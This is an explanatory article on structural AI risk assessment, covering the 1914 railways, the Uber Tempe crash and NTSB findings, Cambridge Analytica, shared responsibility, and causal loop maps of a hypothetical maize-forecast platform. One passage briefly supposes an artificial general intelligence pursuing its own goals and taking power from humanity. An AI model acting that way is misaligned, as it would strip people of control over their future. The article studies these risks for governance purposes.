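# Structural Approaches to AI Risk Assessment

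## What a structural assessment asks and where the idea came from

A structural assessment of AI risk examines how AI changes the incentives, markets and institutions around it, and how these shape the AI that companies and governments build and use. It looks for harm that can arise when nobody misuses a system and nothing malfunctions. AI governance researchers borrowed the idea from the social sciences in 2019 and explained it with a case more than a century old.

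Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used the European railways before the First World War as their example of a technology that may have raised the risk of disaster while working as its builders intended. By 1914 the continental powers planned to send millions of conscripts to their frontiers by train. A double-track line could carry 12 trains a day in 1870 and 60 on the eve of the war, according to Derrick's talk for the UK National Archives, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. The schedules interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise had to do it quickly and all at once. Germany's war plan also relied on beating France before Russia's slower army was ready. Each day of Russian preparation made that plan less workable, and in the last days of July 1914 the German generals pressed their government to act.

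Historians dispute how much of this explains the war. A. J. P. Taylor made the boldest claim, that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg finds it largely correct that Russia's general mobilisation cut off a possible settlement, but adds that governments had begun to look for one only because such military measures frightened them. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war anyway, so the order in which the armies mobilised hardly matters. Van Evera (1984) counts railways among the inventions that helped defenders, and stresses that people at the time wrongly believed attackers would win quickly. Even the German plan looks less rigid than it once did. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning*, papers that came to light after the Cold War show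 that Alfred von Schlieffen, the general the plan is named after, tried out many alternatives.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged the dispute and offered the railways only as an illustration. Still, the dispute shows that a structural explanation has to establish that the same leaders, with the same aims, would have acted differently with different technology. If Copeland is right about Germany's aims, slower trains might have done little more than delay the war.

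### Accidents, misuse and what they leave out

Ordinary risk assessment starts from a hazard, which PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The assessor estimates how likely the hazard is to occur, how severe the damage would be, and how many people and buildings are in the area it would affect. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the United Nations' disaster-risk glossary, calls this last factor exposure. Suppose a river floods a plain once in fifty years on average, and a flood does $20,000 of damage to each of the 200 houses there. The expected loss is 1/50 × 200 × $20,000, or $80,000 a year.

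That sum treats the number of houses as fixed. Suppose the town builds an embankment that halves the frequency of floods, and families who feel safe behind it build another 300 houses. The expected loss becomes 1/100 × 500 × $20,000, or $100,000 a year. The risk has gone up even though the embankment works as designed. This is an indirect effect, meaning one that reaches people through changes in the behaviour of others, in prices or in institutions. If the town responds to the larger losses by raising the embankment, and the higher embankment attracts still more houses, the chain of causes returns to its start and forms a feedback loop. This is a reinforcing loop because it amplifies the first change. A balancing loop dampens the first change, as would happen if rising insurance premiums discouraged people from building there.

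Writing on AI risk in the 2010s paid little attention to effects of this sort. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that it usually divided the risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when their designers specify the wrong objective. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user means harm, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election. Engineers try to prevent accidents by making systems more robust and easier to understand, while companies and governments address misuse by restricting access and punishing offenders.

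Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that this had been useful, but they objected that both halves direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. They argued that the chain of causes is often much longer and offers more places to intervene. Safety engineers also tend to look further back. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, uses "hazard" for any condition of a system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so, and it counts the organisational and social practices of AI development as hazards.

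### The two questions

A structural assessment looks further back in the causal chain, at what social scientists call structure: the incentives, rules, resources and relationships that limit and steer what people and organisations do. The structure around an AI company includes liability law, a rival's release date and investors' terms for further funding. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Structure matters because well-intentioned and competent agents can still produce disasters together. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on problems from game theory, starts from this observation. Societies have built treaties, contracts, regulators and market rules over centuries to prevent such disasters, but AI systems that deal with one another in similar situations mostly lack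 any equivalent.

A structural assessment then puts two questions: how does AI change structure, and how does structure change decisions about AI?

The best-known example of how AI could change structure concerns nuclear deterrence. A state that could still strike back after a surprise attack has little reason to fire first. If AI helped a rival find its hidden submarines and missile launchers, the state would be less sure it could strike back, and in a crisis even a government with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate early. Any war that followed might involve no AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said the plausibility of this scenario remained to be seen. It is a conjecture about pressures, and no case has been observed.

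Zwetsloot and Dafoe use a real event to show how structure influences AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. By their account, investigations later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers were under pressures that better sensors would not have removed. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

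In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) extend this second line of inquiry to whole companies. They compare the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that the organisations now building AI face the same pressures, however capable their systems become. All three cases ended in disaster, so the comparison doesn't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid one.

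The two questions can also be linked. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) describes companies that release systems early and cut corners on safety to stay ahead, while governments worried about national security put more public money into AI, which sharpens the competition between the companies. An assessor who asked only one of the two questions would miss half of this reinforcing feedback loop.

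### The 2019 call for a structural approach

Later in 2019, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and two colleagues at the London company Cervest applied the perspective to assessment in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*. They argued that AI ethics had taken an "agency" approach, which improves the technology and holds particular actors responsible, and called for a "structural" approach to assessing AI's effects as well.

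Their most telling case is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook users' data for political advertising. The scandal and the regulators' response centred on the illegal sharing of data. This agency approach dealt with the breach but not with the wider practice of using AI to send each voter a different message. A campaign can do that with lawfully obtained data, and if many campaigns do, elections may change in ways that no single actor is to blame for.

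They also borrowed an example from medicine. Reviewers of a study that found antibiotics eased the symptoms of a disease worried that publishing it might lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics and so speed up the spread of resistant bacteria. The researchers had done nothing unethical and their finding was useful, but harm could come from how thousands of other people responded to it. The same reasoning led Schim van der Loeff and colleagues to ask what traders and governments might do with an accurate AI forecast of crop failures.

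They offered little on method and acknowledged this, writing that they could not supply a technical road map because the problem has no mathematical solution. They recommended instead that ethics codes cover structural as well as individual causes, that social scientists and policymakers help to write them, and that independent regulators enforce the rules. These are sensible suggestions about who should take part, but they give an assessor no way to trace an indirect effect, estimate its size, or distinguish a real effect from a plausible story.

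### A perspective or a category

Writers on the subject use "structural" in two ways, and the choice decides which questions make sense.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structural risk as a perspective that can be applied to any risk. Taking this perspective means examining how incentives make harmful actions more likely, even among competent people who mean well. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and also had structural causes. Someone who floods the internet with machine-written misinformation is misusing a language model, but the model may have become available because researchers gain reputation by publishing their work.

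On this reading, the structural perspective applies to every risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Dividing each risk among its causes does not work either when the causes do harm only in combination. Suppose the Uber crash needed both the commercial pressure and an engineer's decision to give in to it. Removing either would have prevented the crash, so structure and individual conduct would each account for 100 per cent of the risk, and the shares would add up to 200 per cent. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures.

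Many people still make claims about what share of AI risk is structural. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or its long-term prospects) is structural in the same way as climate change. That claim can be true or false only if structural risk is a category with boundaries. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already treated structural risks as a third kind, alongside accident and misuse risks.

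Kilian goes furthest in this direction. The 2025 revision of the paper calls structural risks a distinct category and sorts them into three groups: those that begin in existing structures, such as programmers' norm of releasing their work openly; those that begin with an AI system, such as the effect of social media algorithms on politics; and harmful feedback loops. The boundaries are not very clear. Kilian admits that it is hard to decide which cause came first, and that structural risks are hard to disentangle and may be clearer as a perspective.

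Whether structural risk is treated as a category or a perspective has practical consequences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm. It names four overlapping areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and defines structural risks as harms that a change in one person or one system would not have prevented. It leaves this category out of scope because structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily supply. The perspective is much harder to leave out, since the commercial pressure that might lead a company to weaken its safeguards against misuse is part of the problem of misuse. For an assessment, it is safer to treat structure as a perspective and keep the category as shorthand for risks in which incentives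 matter most.

### Structural, systemic and sociotechnical

"Systemic" is often used in place of "structural", but "structural" describes where the causes of a harm lie, while "systemic" means that the harm falls on a whole system, such as a financial market. Commercial pressure, a structural cause, contributed to the Uber crash, which killed one person and threatened no wider system. A lone saboteur who brought down a national payment network would do systemic harm with few structural causes.

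Usage is looser than this. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the harms they want a structural approach to find. The International AI Safety Report 2026 separates systemic risks from malicious use and malfunctions, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* gives risks to the labour market as the example. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies the term to harms that emerge when AI systems communicate with one another, such as a group splitting into opposed factions. EU law defines the term more narrowly still, for AI models.

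"Sociotechnical" describes the system under study, in which people, technology and organisations work together and change one another. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) links this term to "structural" by proposing to trace an organisation's decisions first to structural risks and then to sociotechnical harms. Under this approach, a company in which commercial aims dominate carries a structural risk of monopolistic practices, which may lead to harms such as greater inequality and distorted access to markets.

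### The steps of an assessment

The work that the 2019 papers called for breaks down into roughly these steps, though an assessor may well have to return to an earlier one:

1. Check whether an assessment of individual actors would already catch the harm.
2. Set a boundary and map the causal pathways, the chains of causes that lead from a development in AI to a harm or benefit.
3. Model the incentives that competitors create for one another.
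4. Simulate how feedback loops play out over time.
5. Model how harm spreads through systems that many people share or that interact.
6. Measure the indirect effects of AI already in use.
7. Use expert judgement, scenarios and games where measurements run out.
8. Estimate likelihoods, and compare past predictions with what happened.
9. Settle who carries out the assessment and who has to act on it.

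## How it differs from assessing individual actors

In an actor-focused assessment, the assessor looks for the person, company or system whose conduct or failure would cause a harm. The assessor can choose between this and a structural assessment by asking whether the risk would fall much if one actor behaved better.

### The test of changing one actor

Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that people who think about risk in different ways imagine different changes that would reduce it. Someone worried about misuse imagines a malicious person having different motives or lacking access to the technology. Someone worried about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Someone taking the structural perspective assumes that in many situations such changes would leave the level of risk about the same.

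Suppose a hundred safety drivers supervise self-driving test cars, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of missing a pedestrian, with fatal results. The expected toll is one death a year. Replacing one of them with a driver who never looks away lowers the expected toll to 0.99, while fitting every car with an automatic brake that prevents half of these collisions lowers it to 0.5. The perfect driver might still have prevented one particular death, and in hindsight almost any single crash can be attributed to one person. The test therefore has to be applied to the risk, meaning how often such harms happen across everyone in a similar position.

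Stopping one actor does less to reduce the risk when another takes its place. If a company withdraws a dangerous product and a rival takes over its customers, the public faces much the same danger. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes this point with the analogy of an avalanche that many people could set off, where a policy aimed at individuals has to stop every one of them.

The answer also depends on how large the actor is. One safety driver can change very little, a company can change the risk from its own cars, and a state government can change the risk from every car on its roads. It makes sense to run the test at each level to see where the risk begins to fall.

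If one actor could prevent a harm by behaving differently, policy can target that actor through training, better engineering, restricted access or punishment. Otherwise, policy has to change the conduct of many actors together. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and liability law, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe say regulators often lack the resources and competence. No such authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected his country to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. To restrain all countries at once, governments would need to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, then find ways to monitor compliance and punish violations.

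### The Uber crash and the official investigation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the fatal March 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, to engineers who had switched off emergency braking under pressure to impress. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry nine months after they wrote. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports part of their account and complicates the rest.

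The car had two emergency braking systems. Volvo had installed one at the factory, and Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

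Uber's own software could also brake hard, but it waited for one second after detecting an emergency, a delay Uber said it had added because of concerns about false alarms. The software would not brake at full force merely to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her previous locations each time the classification changed. It did not calculate that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that emergency braking could have prevented the crash is therefore plausible for Volvo's system but wrong for Uber's.

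The pressure to impress is harder to confirm. The NTSB doesn't mention it in its statement of probable cause or in any of its 19 findings. Journalists reported it. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort cite employees and documents for the claim that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to take a ride that April. The unit had reason to worry, because its cars reportedly struggled to drive 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, according to Business Insider, while Waymo had reported more than 5,500 miles in California and General Motors about 1,200. Engineers could have feared both false alarms and giving the chief executive a jerky ride. But an assessor should record the pressure as a reported motive, not an established cause.

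The official record has firmer evidence of a trade-off between safety and speed of development. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, and told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

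An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Better conduct by one person would therefore probably have saved this life, but it may not have lowered the risk of such crashes much, because another operator in the same seat might well have looked away too. Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, yet in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer.

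The risk did fall at the company level. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had put a second person back in the car and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away. It had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking system could stay on.

Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but not those of other companies. Fortune (2018) reported that officials had said that same week that they had no plans to change the state's hands-off approach. In November 2019 the NTSB found that other developers could still test in Arizona as Uber had done. Pennsylvania, by contrast, drew on the crash to write guidance for all developers. To get a permit to test at more than 25 mph, a developer needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Permits were voluntary, but all six developers testing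 in the state had obtained one.

A rule that applies to every developer can still create bad incentives. California makes developers report disengagements, which occur when either the driver or the system ends automated driving. Critics cited by the NTSB point out that a developer could improve its figures by making the system slower to hand over control. Newspapers give developers a reason to do this when they compare 13 miles between disengagements with 5,500.

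### Cambridge Analytica

The test gives different results for two risks in the Cambridge Analytica affair. The first was that a consultancy would unlawfully obtain and exploit Facebook users' data. That risk falls a good deal if the consultancy obeys the law or Facebook guards its data better. The second was that campaigns in general would use AI to tailor messages to each voter, which other firms could still do after Cambridge Analytica closed in 2018.

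Regulators pursued the first risk and did little about the second. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues concluded that nobody could be held accountable for the effects of such targeting, because the causes were structural. But structural causes don't rule out accountability. Nobody was accountable in 2019 largely because few rules covered the practice, and the European Union has since written some. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, allows online targeting with personal data only if people have explicitly consented, and bans profiling based on sensitive data such as religion.

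The test can show that a practice would continue without any one company, but it cannot measure the harm it does. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues, for example, do not estimate how many votes targeted messages change.

### The two approaches compared

| | Actor-focused assessment | Structural assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A person, company or AI system | The incentives, rules, resources and relationships that many actors share |
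| Causal distance | The last step or two before the harm | Several steps back, sometimes by years |
| Evidence needed | What the actor did, knew and could have done | How other actors behave under the same pressures and under different ones |
| Typical remedy | Training, redesign, restricted access, suspension, punishment | Regulation, liability law, common standards, international agreements |
| Who is answerable | Whoever caused the harm or failed to prevent it | Everyone who helps to maintain the conditions or could change them, to different degrees |

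In practice, the most important difference is the evidence each approach needs. Uber's cameras recorded where the operator was looking in the seconds before the crash, but an assessor cannot observe what the engineers would have done if Waymo had not been so far ahead. Finding that out requires comparisons that a single crash cannot provide, such as between companies under more and less commercial pressure.

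### Does "accident" hide negligence?

Some critics object to the terms "accident" and "misuse" themselves. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger argues that "accident" suggests an unpredictable event and so absolves developers who should have known better. In the discussion below the post, Krueger adds that "a known side-effect is not an accident." Krueger also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks the usual case lies between the two, with fairly selfish people accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

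Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that people are often blamed for accidents. A driver who closes their eyes on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident but is still to blame. Byrnes wanted to keep a word for cases in which an AI system does something its designers never wanted, however reckless they had been. Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of "accident", which evidence won't settle. He did agree that accident and misuse don't cover everything, such as a war in which both sides use advanced AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. Each side's AI would have done what its generals asked, and neither side need have had bad intentions.

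The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, shared Krueger's dislike of the word "accident". In a statement attached to the report on the Uber crash, he wrote that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. Krueger made a similar complaint in a comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post, which had described the crash as partly an accident. Krueger found it hard to believe that the engineers had not realised they were making the car less safe, and thought they had put looking good first. The NTSB's findings support the first claim better than the second. Uber knew that its software would make mistakes and left the operator to catch them, but the reasons it gave investigators were technical.

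One of the post's own authors made a more radical criticism in the reply to Krueger. When something goes wrong, this author wrote, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and it is often a complicated mixture of all three. The author considered it confusing and probably unnecessary to sort risks into misuse, accident and structural according to which cause is mostly responsible, since it is unclear what "mostly" means. This is a good reason to distrust the labels, but it does not undermine the test of what would happen if one actor changed, because that test can be applied without deciding which category a risk belongs to.

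Researchers still divide AI risks into misalignment and misuse, despite criticism of such two-way divisions. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. If it pursued goals of its own, it might take power from humanity. If it faithfully obeyed its owners, they would hold more power than any technology gives people today. Making the AI obedient could therefore shift the danger to the people who control it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that good governance seems essential, a factor outside both categories.

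### Responsibility without a single culprit

Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, argued in a comment on Krueger's post that if the word "accident" can excuse people, so can "structural". Shah wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

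The objection has real force, since a company that profits from a race has every reason to describe the race as something that happened to it. But pressure on a decision does not settle who is to blame for it. Krueger suggests borrowing a scale from the law, which grades people by what they knew and wanted:

- Intent: the person wanted the harm.
- Oblique intent: the harm was a known side effect. English courts require that it was virtually certain and that the person realised this.
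- Recklessness: the person knew there was a chance of harm and went ahead.
- Negligence: the person should have known.
- Accident: nobody could have expected the person to know.

Nothing in the official record suggests that anyone in the Uber case belongs at the top of this scale. The operator knew that the company banned phones and why, which looks like recklessness. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised how automation makes operators inattentive, which looks like negligence. If managers did see the danger and still took the second person out of the car, they were reckless. These are interpretations of the NTSB's facts, not legal findings, because the NTSB does not assign blame. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Only the operator, the person nearest the harm, was held criminally responsible, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023.

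The scale also shows why a structural assessment need not excuse anyone. Once someone has publicly described a danger, people who carry on as before can no longer claim ignorance, and conduct that was negligent becomes reckless. Arizona's officials could say in 2017, but not in 2019, that they had not foreseen such a crash.

The scale works less well for people whose own contribution is small and lawful. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory for such cases in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her central example is a single mother who faces homelessness although every landlord, employer and official she deals with follows the law and normal practice. Young distinguishes liability, which assigns blame to a culprit for past actions, from a forward-looking responsibility shared by everyone whose actions help produce the unjust outcome. People meet this second responsibility,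 which exists alongside liability, by working together to change the conditions.

Young argues that how much each person or organisation should do depends on their power over the process, the privilege they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act collectively. Young was writing about housing and sweatshops, but the same considerations can distinguish between the parties involved in self-driving tests. Regulators have the most power. The companies and their investors gain from faster testing. Residents who cross the roads have the strongest interest in change. Engineers can act together through professional bodies, one of which, SAE International, had published guidelines for on-road testing three years before the crash.

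Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that Young is too lenient, because people who keep failing in their duty to help change unjust conditions eventually deserve blame. This seems right, and it connects the two kinds of responsibility, since someone who neglects a shared duty for long enough is individually at fault.

The NTSB used both approaches in its Tempe inquiry, without naming either. The probable cause it identified concerns one operator with a phone, which explains this particular death. Yet the Board had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation behind crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018, with different drivers and less automated cars. One of its six recommendations after Tempe went to Uber. The other five asked the federal regulator, the state of Arizona and the national association of motor vehicle administrators to ensure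 that someone checks a developer's safety plan before the developer tests on public roads.

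## Setting the boundary and mapping the causal pathways

When better conduct by any one actor would barely change a risk, the assessor must decide how much of the surrounding world to examine. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI platform that predicts how climate change will affect harvests. It forecasts that in five years' time maize yields will fall by 20 per cent in region X, which grows 10 per cent of the world's maize. Prices rise steeply, growers hoard their crop, and governments ban exports, as large exporting countries did in 2008. In another version, a powerful country learns that its land is deteriorating faster than its weaker neighbour's, which gives it a reason to seize the neighbour's fields.

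### What to include

Before mapping the causal pathways, an assessor chooses which change in AI to assess, which outcomes matter, how long a period to cover, and which people and institutions to include within the boundary.

The assessor should state the change in AI as a comparison between a world in which the platform publishes its forecast and one in which the shortage comes as a surprise. The climate will cut region X's yields in both, so only the differences between them are effects of AI. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues do not separate the effects of the forecast from those of the shortage. They warn that a price rise would hurt the roughly 820 million people who already lack secure access to food, but an unannounced shortage would raise prices too, perhaps more sharply.

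The outcomes here might be the price of maize, hunger, fighting over land and the loss of forest to new fields. The time span of the assessment can determine whether some of these appear to get better or worse. When traders store grain this year, they raise the price of maize now, but if they sell it in the year of the bad harvest, they lower the price when people most need it. An assessment covering only the first twelve months would include the price rise and miss the later benefit.

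The boundary matters just as much. An assessor who looks only at the platform and its customers might see a grain trader buy an accurate forecast and make money, and find nothing wrong. A wider boundary would include the harvest in region X, which grows 10 per cent of the world's maize. If the region loses 20 per cent of its harvest, world output falls by 2 per cent. If each 1 per cent of missing maize raises the price by 5 per cent, the price rises by 10 per cent. If growers and governments elsewhere then become alarmed and hold back another 3 per cent of world output, the shortage grows to 5 per cent and the total price rise to 25 per cent. More than half of that rise comes from places where the harvest was good, so an assessor who stopped at the borders of region X would miss it.

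The boundary has to stop somewhere. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, take a rule for setting it from system dynamics, a method of studying feedback that the engineer Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s. The rule is that modellers should include everything relevant to the problem, whether or not they have data on it, and nothing more. Leaving a factor out for lack of data amounts to assuming that its effect is zero, which Martin and colleagues call "probably the wrongest assumption of them all". In some diagrams, system dynamics modellers draw a small cloud where something leaves the model and they assume it stops mattering. They then make a habit of "challenging the clouds", which means questioning that assumption. A map of the maize market might show the crop that goes to fuel plants disappearing into a cloud, which would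 be a mistake because Schim van der Loeff and colleagues list biofuel production among the causes of the 2008 food crisis.

Where to draw the boundary is partly a question of values. *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring* (Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann, 2022) reviews research on boundary critique, which holds that what people consider relevant depends on what they are trying to achieve. A trade ministry and an aid agency would draw different boundaries around the same shortage without either making a technical error. But a group with a narrow boundary tends to overlook side effects beyond it and to consider only the solutions within it. An assessor should at least write down what the boundary leaves out and why.

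### Drawing the loops

In a causal loop diagram, the assessor writes down variables and joins them with arrows. A variable has to be something that can rise or fall, so "export bans" becomes "countries restricting exports". A plus sign on an arrow means that, other things being equal, the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. Beginners often misread the plus sign because it also covers decreases. If less rain means a smaller harvest, for example, the arrow from rain to harvest has a plus sign. Two short parallel lines across an arrow mark a delay.

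A loop is reinforcing if its arrows have an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if they have an odd number, because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change and two reversals cancel out. Hoarding, for example, creates a reinforcing loop. When the price of grain rises, growers who expect it to rise further hold back more grain (plus). The more they hold back, the less reaches the market (minus), and the less there is on the market, the higher the price (minus). The two minus signs cancel out, so the first price rise leads to another.

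| Response to a higher maize price | Path back to the price | Minus signs | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | price → (+) grain held back → (−) grain on the market → (−) price | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Export bans | price → (+) countries restricting exports → (−) grain on the world market → (−) price | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Land conflict | price → (+) value of farmland → (+) fighting over land → (−, delayed) grain on the market → (−) price | 2 | Reinforcing |
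| Planting elsewhere | price → (+) area planted → (+, delayed) grain on the market → (−) price | 1 | Balancing |
| Released reserves | price → (+) public grain released → (+) grain on the market → (−) price | 1 | Balancing |
| Using less | price → (−) maize used for fuel and animal feed → (+) price | 1 | Balancing |

In this map, the forecast raises the price that growers and traders expect. The map takes hoarding, export bans and land conflict from Schim van der Loeff and colleagues, who treat conflict as an end point and do not trace its effects back to the harvest. The balancing loops are added here because a map with only reinforcing loops will always show a spiral. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues do say that early warning would help governments protect land and prepare for shortages, but their account of the dangers leaves out the ordinary ways in which high prices lead to lower ones.

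The delays are important. Growers can hold back grain on the day they read the forecast, and a government can ban exports within weeks, but a new crop takes at least a season and new fields take longer. Farmers elsewhere have time to plant more if they get five years' warning, but not if they get two months'. The same platform might therefore calm the market with a long-range forecast and unsettle it with a short-range one. The diagram can't show whether planting would outpace hoarding, so answering that question requires equations and a simulation.

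A balancing loop can do harm. If farmers clear forest to plant more maize, the price falls but the forest is gone, a danger that Schim van der Loeff and colleagues mention. A balancing loop can also fail when people need it. Governments can release reserves only if they have some, and run-down stocks were another cause of the 2008 crisis.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Every loop in the table runs through people who may have read the forecast, so publishing it can make it wrong or make it right. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this influence performativity. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there and the road fills up. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued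 in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true. If ŷ is the forecast and R(ŷ) is the outcome after it is published, the forecaster needs a figure for which ŷ = R(ŷ). Suppose yields in region X would fall by 20 per cent without a warning, and farmers recover one point, through irrigation and hardier seed, for every four points of decline forecast. Then R(ŷ) = 20 − 0.25ŷ. If the platform publishes 20, yields fall by 15 per cent and the forecast looks wrong. If it publishes 16, farmers recover four points and yields fall by exactly 16 per cent.

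Such a figure must exist if outcomes lie within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. But governments often make outcomes jump. Suppose the price of maize would rise by 15 per cent if public reserves stayed shut and by 5 per cent if they were opened, and the government opens them only when the forecast rise is above 10 per cent. Any forecast above 10 per cent would then lead to a rise of 5 per cent, and any other forecast to a rise of 15 per cent, so no forecast that the platform could publish would come true.

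This makes it hard to judge such a platform by its record, since a warning that prevented a shortage will look like a false alarm. The opposite case, where a forecast helps bring about what it predicts, is more worrying. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can be accurate either by learning how the world works or by steering the world towards the forecast. If enough traders act on a prediction of high prices by stocking up on grain, they may cause those prices themselves.

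Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest that the platform should share its results conditionally, only with appropriate parties, and coordinate with the regulators who monitor food prices. This would reduce hoarding if the recipients kept the forecast private and did not trade on it. If they did trade on it, the price would move anyway, and poorer buyers would see the change without knowing the reason. Farmers elsewhere would also lose a warning that might have led them to plant more.

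### A checklist for what the map leaves out

Kilian's framework is useful for finding causes that the makers of a map forgot. All three of its classes of cause appear in the maize case. The existing structures include low reserves, the laws that let governments ban exports, and the platform's need to sell its forecast to whoever pays most. The AI cause is the forecast, which lets some people learn of a shortage years before others. The third class, feedback loops, is already on the map.

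Kilian then names three drivers of structural risk (trust, power and incentives) and looks for each at levels ranging from individuals to institutions, states and the whole world. The table above lists many incentives but has almost nothing on trust or power.

Power affects who benefits. A trader who sees the forecast early can buy land or grain at today's price from a smallholder who doesn't know about it. Between states, the same news about failing soil creates a threat of annexation only where the country that receives it is stronger than its neighbour.

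Looking for trust adds a feedback loop. When countries ban grain exports, importing governments lose trust in trade and stockpile grain. The path runs from price → (+) countries restricting exports → (−) trust in trade → (−) stockpiling by importers → (−) grain on the market → (−) price. It has four minus signs, an even number, so the loop is reinforcing. Households can also stockpile if they stop trusting shops to stay stocked. At the global level, the checklist prompts the assessor to ask whether any agreement limits export bans and whether governments would keep to it in a crisis.

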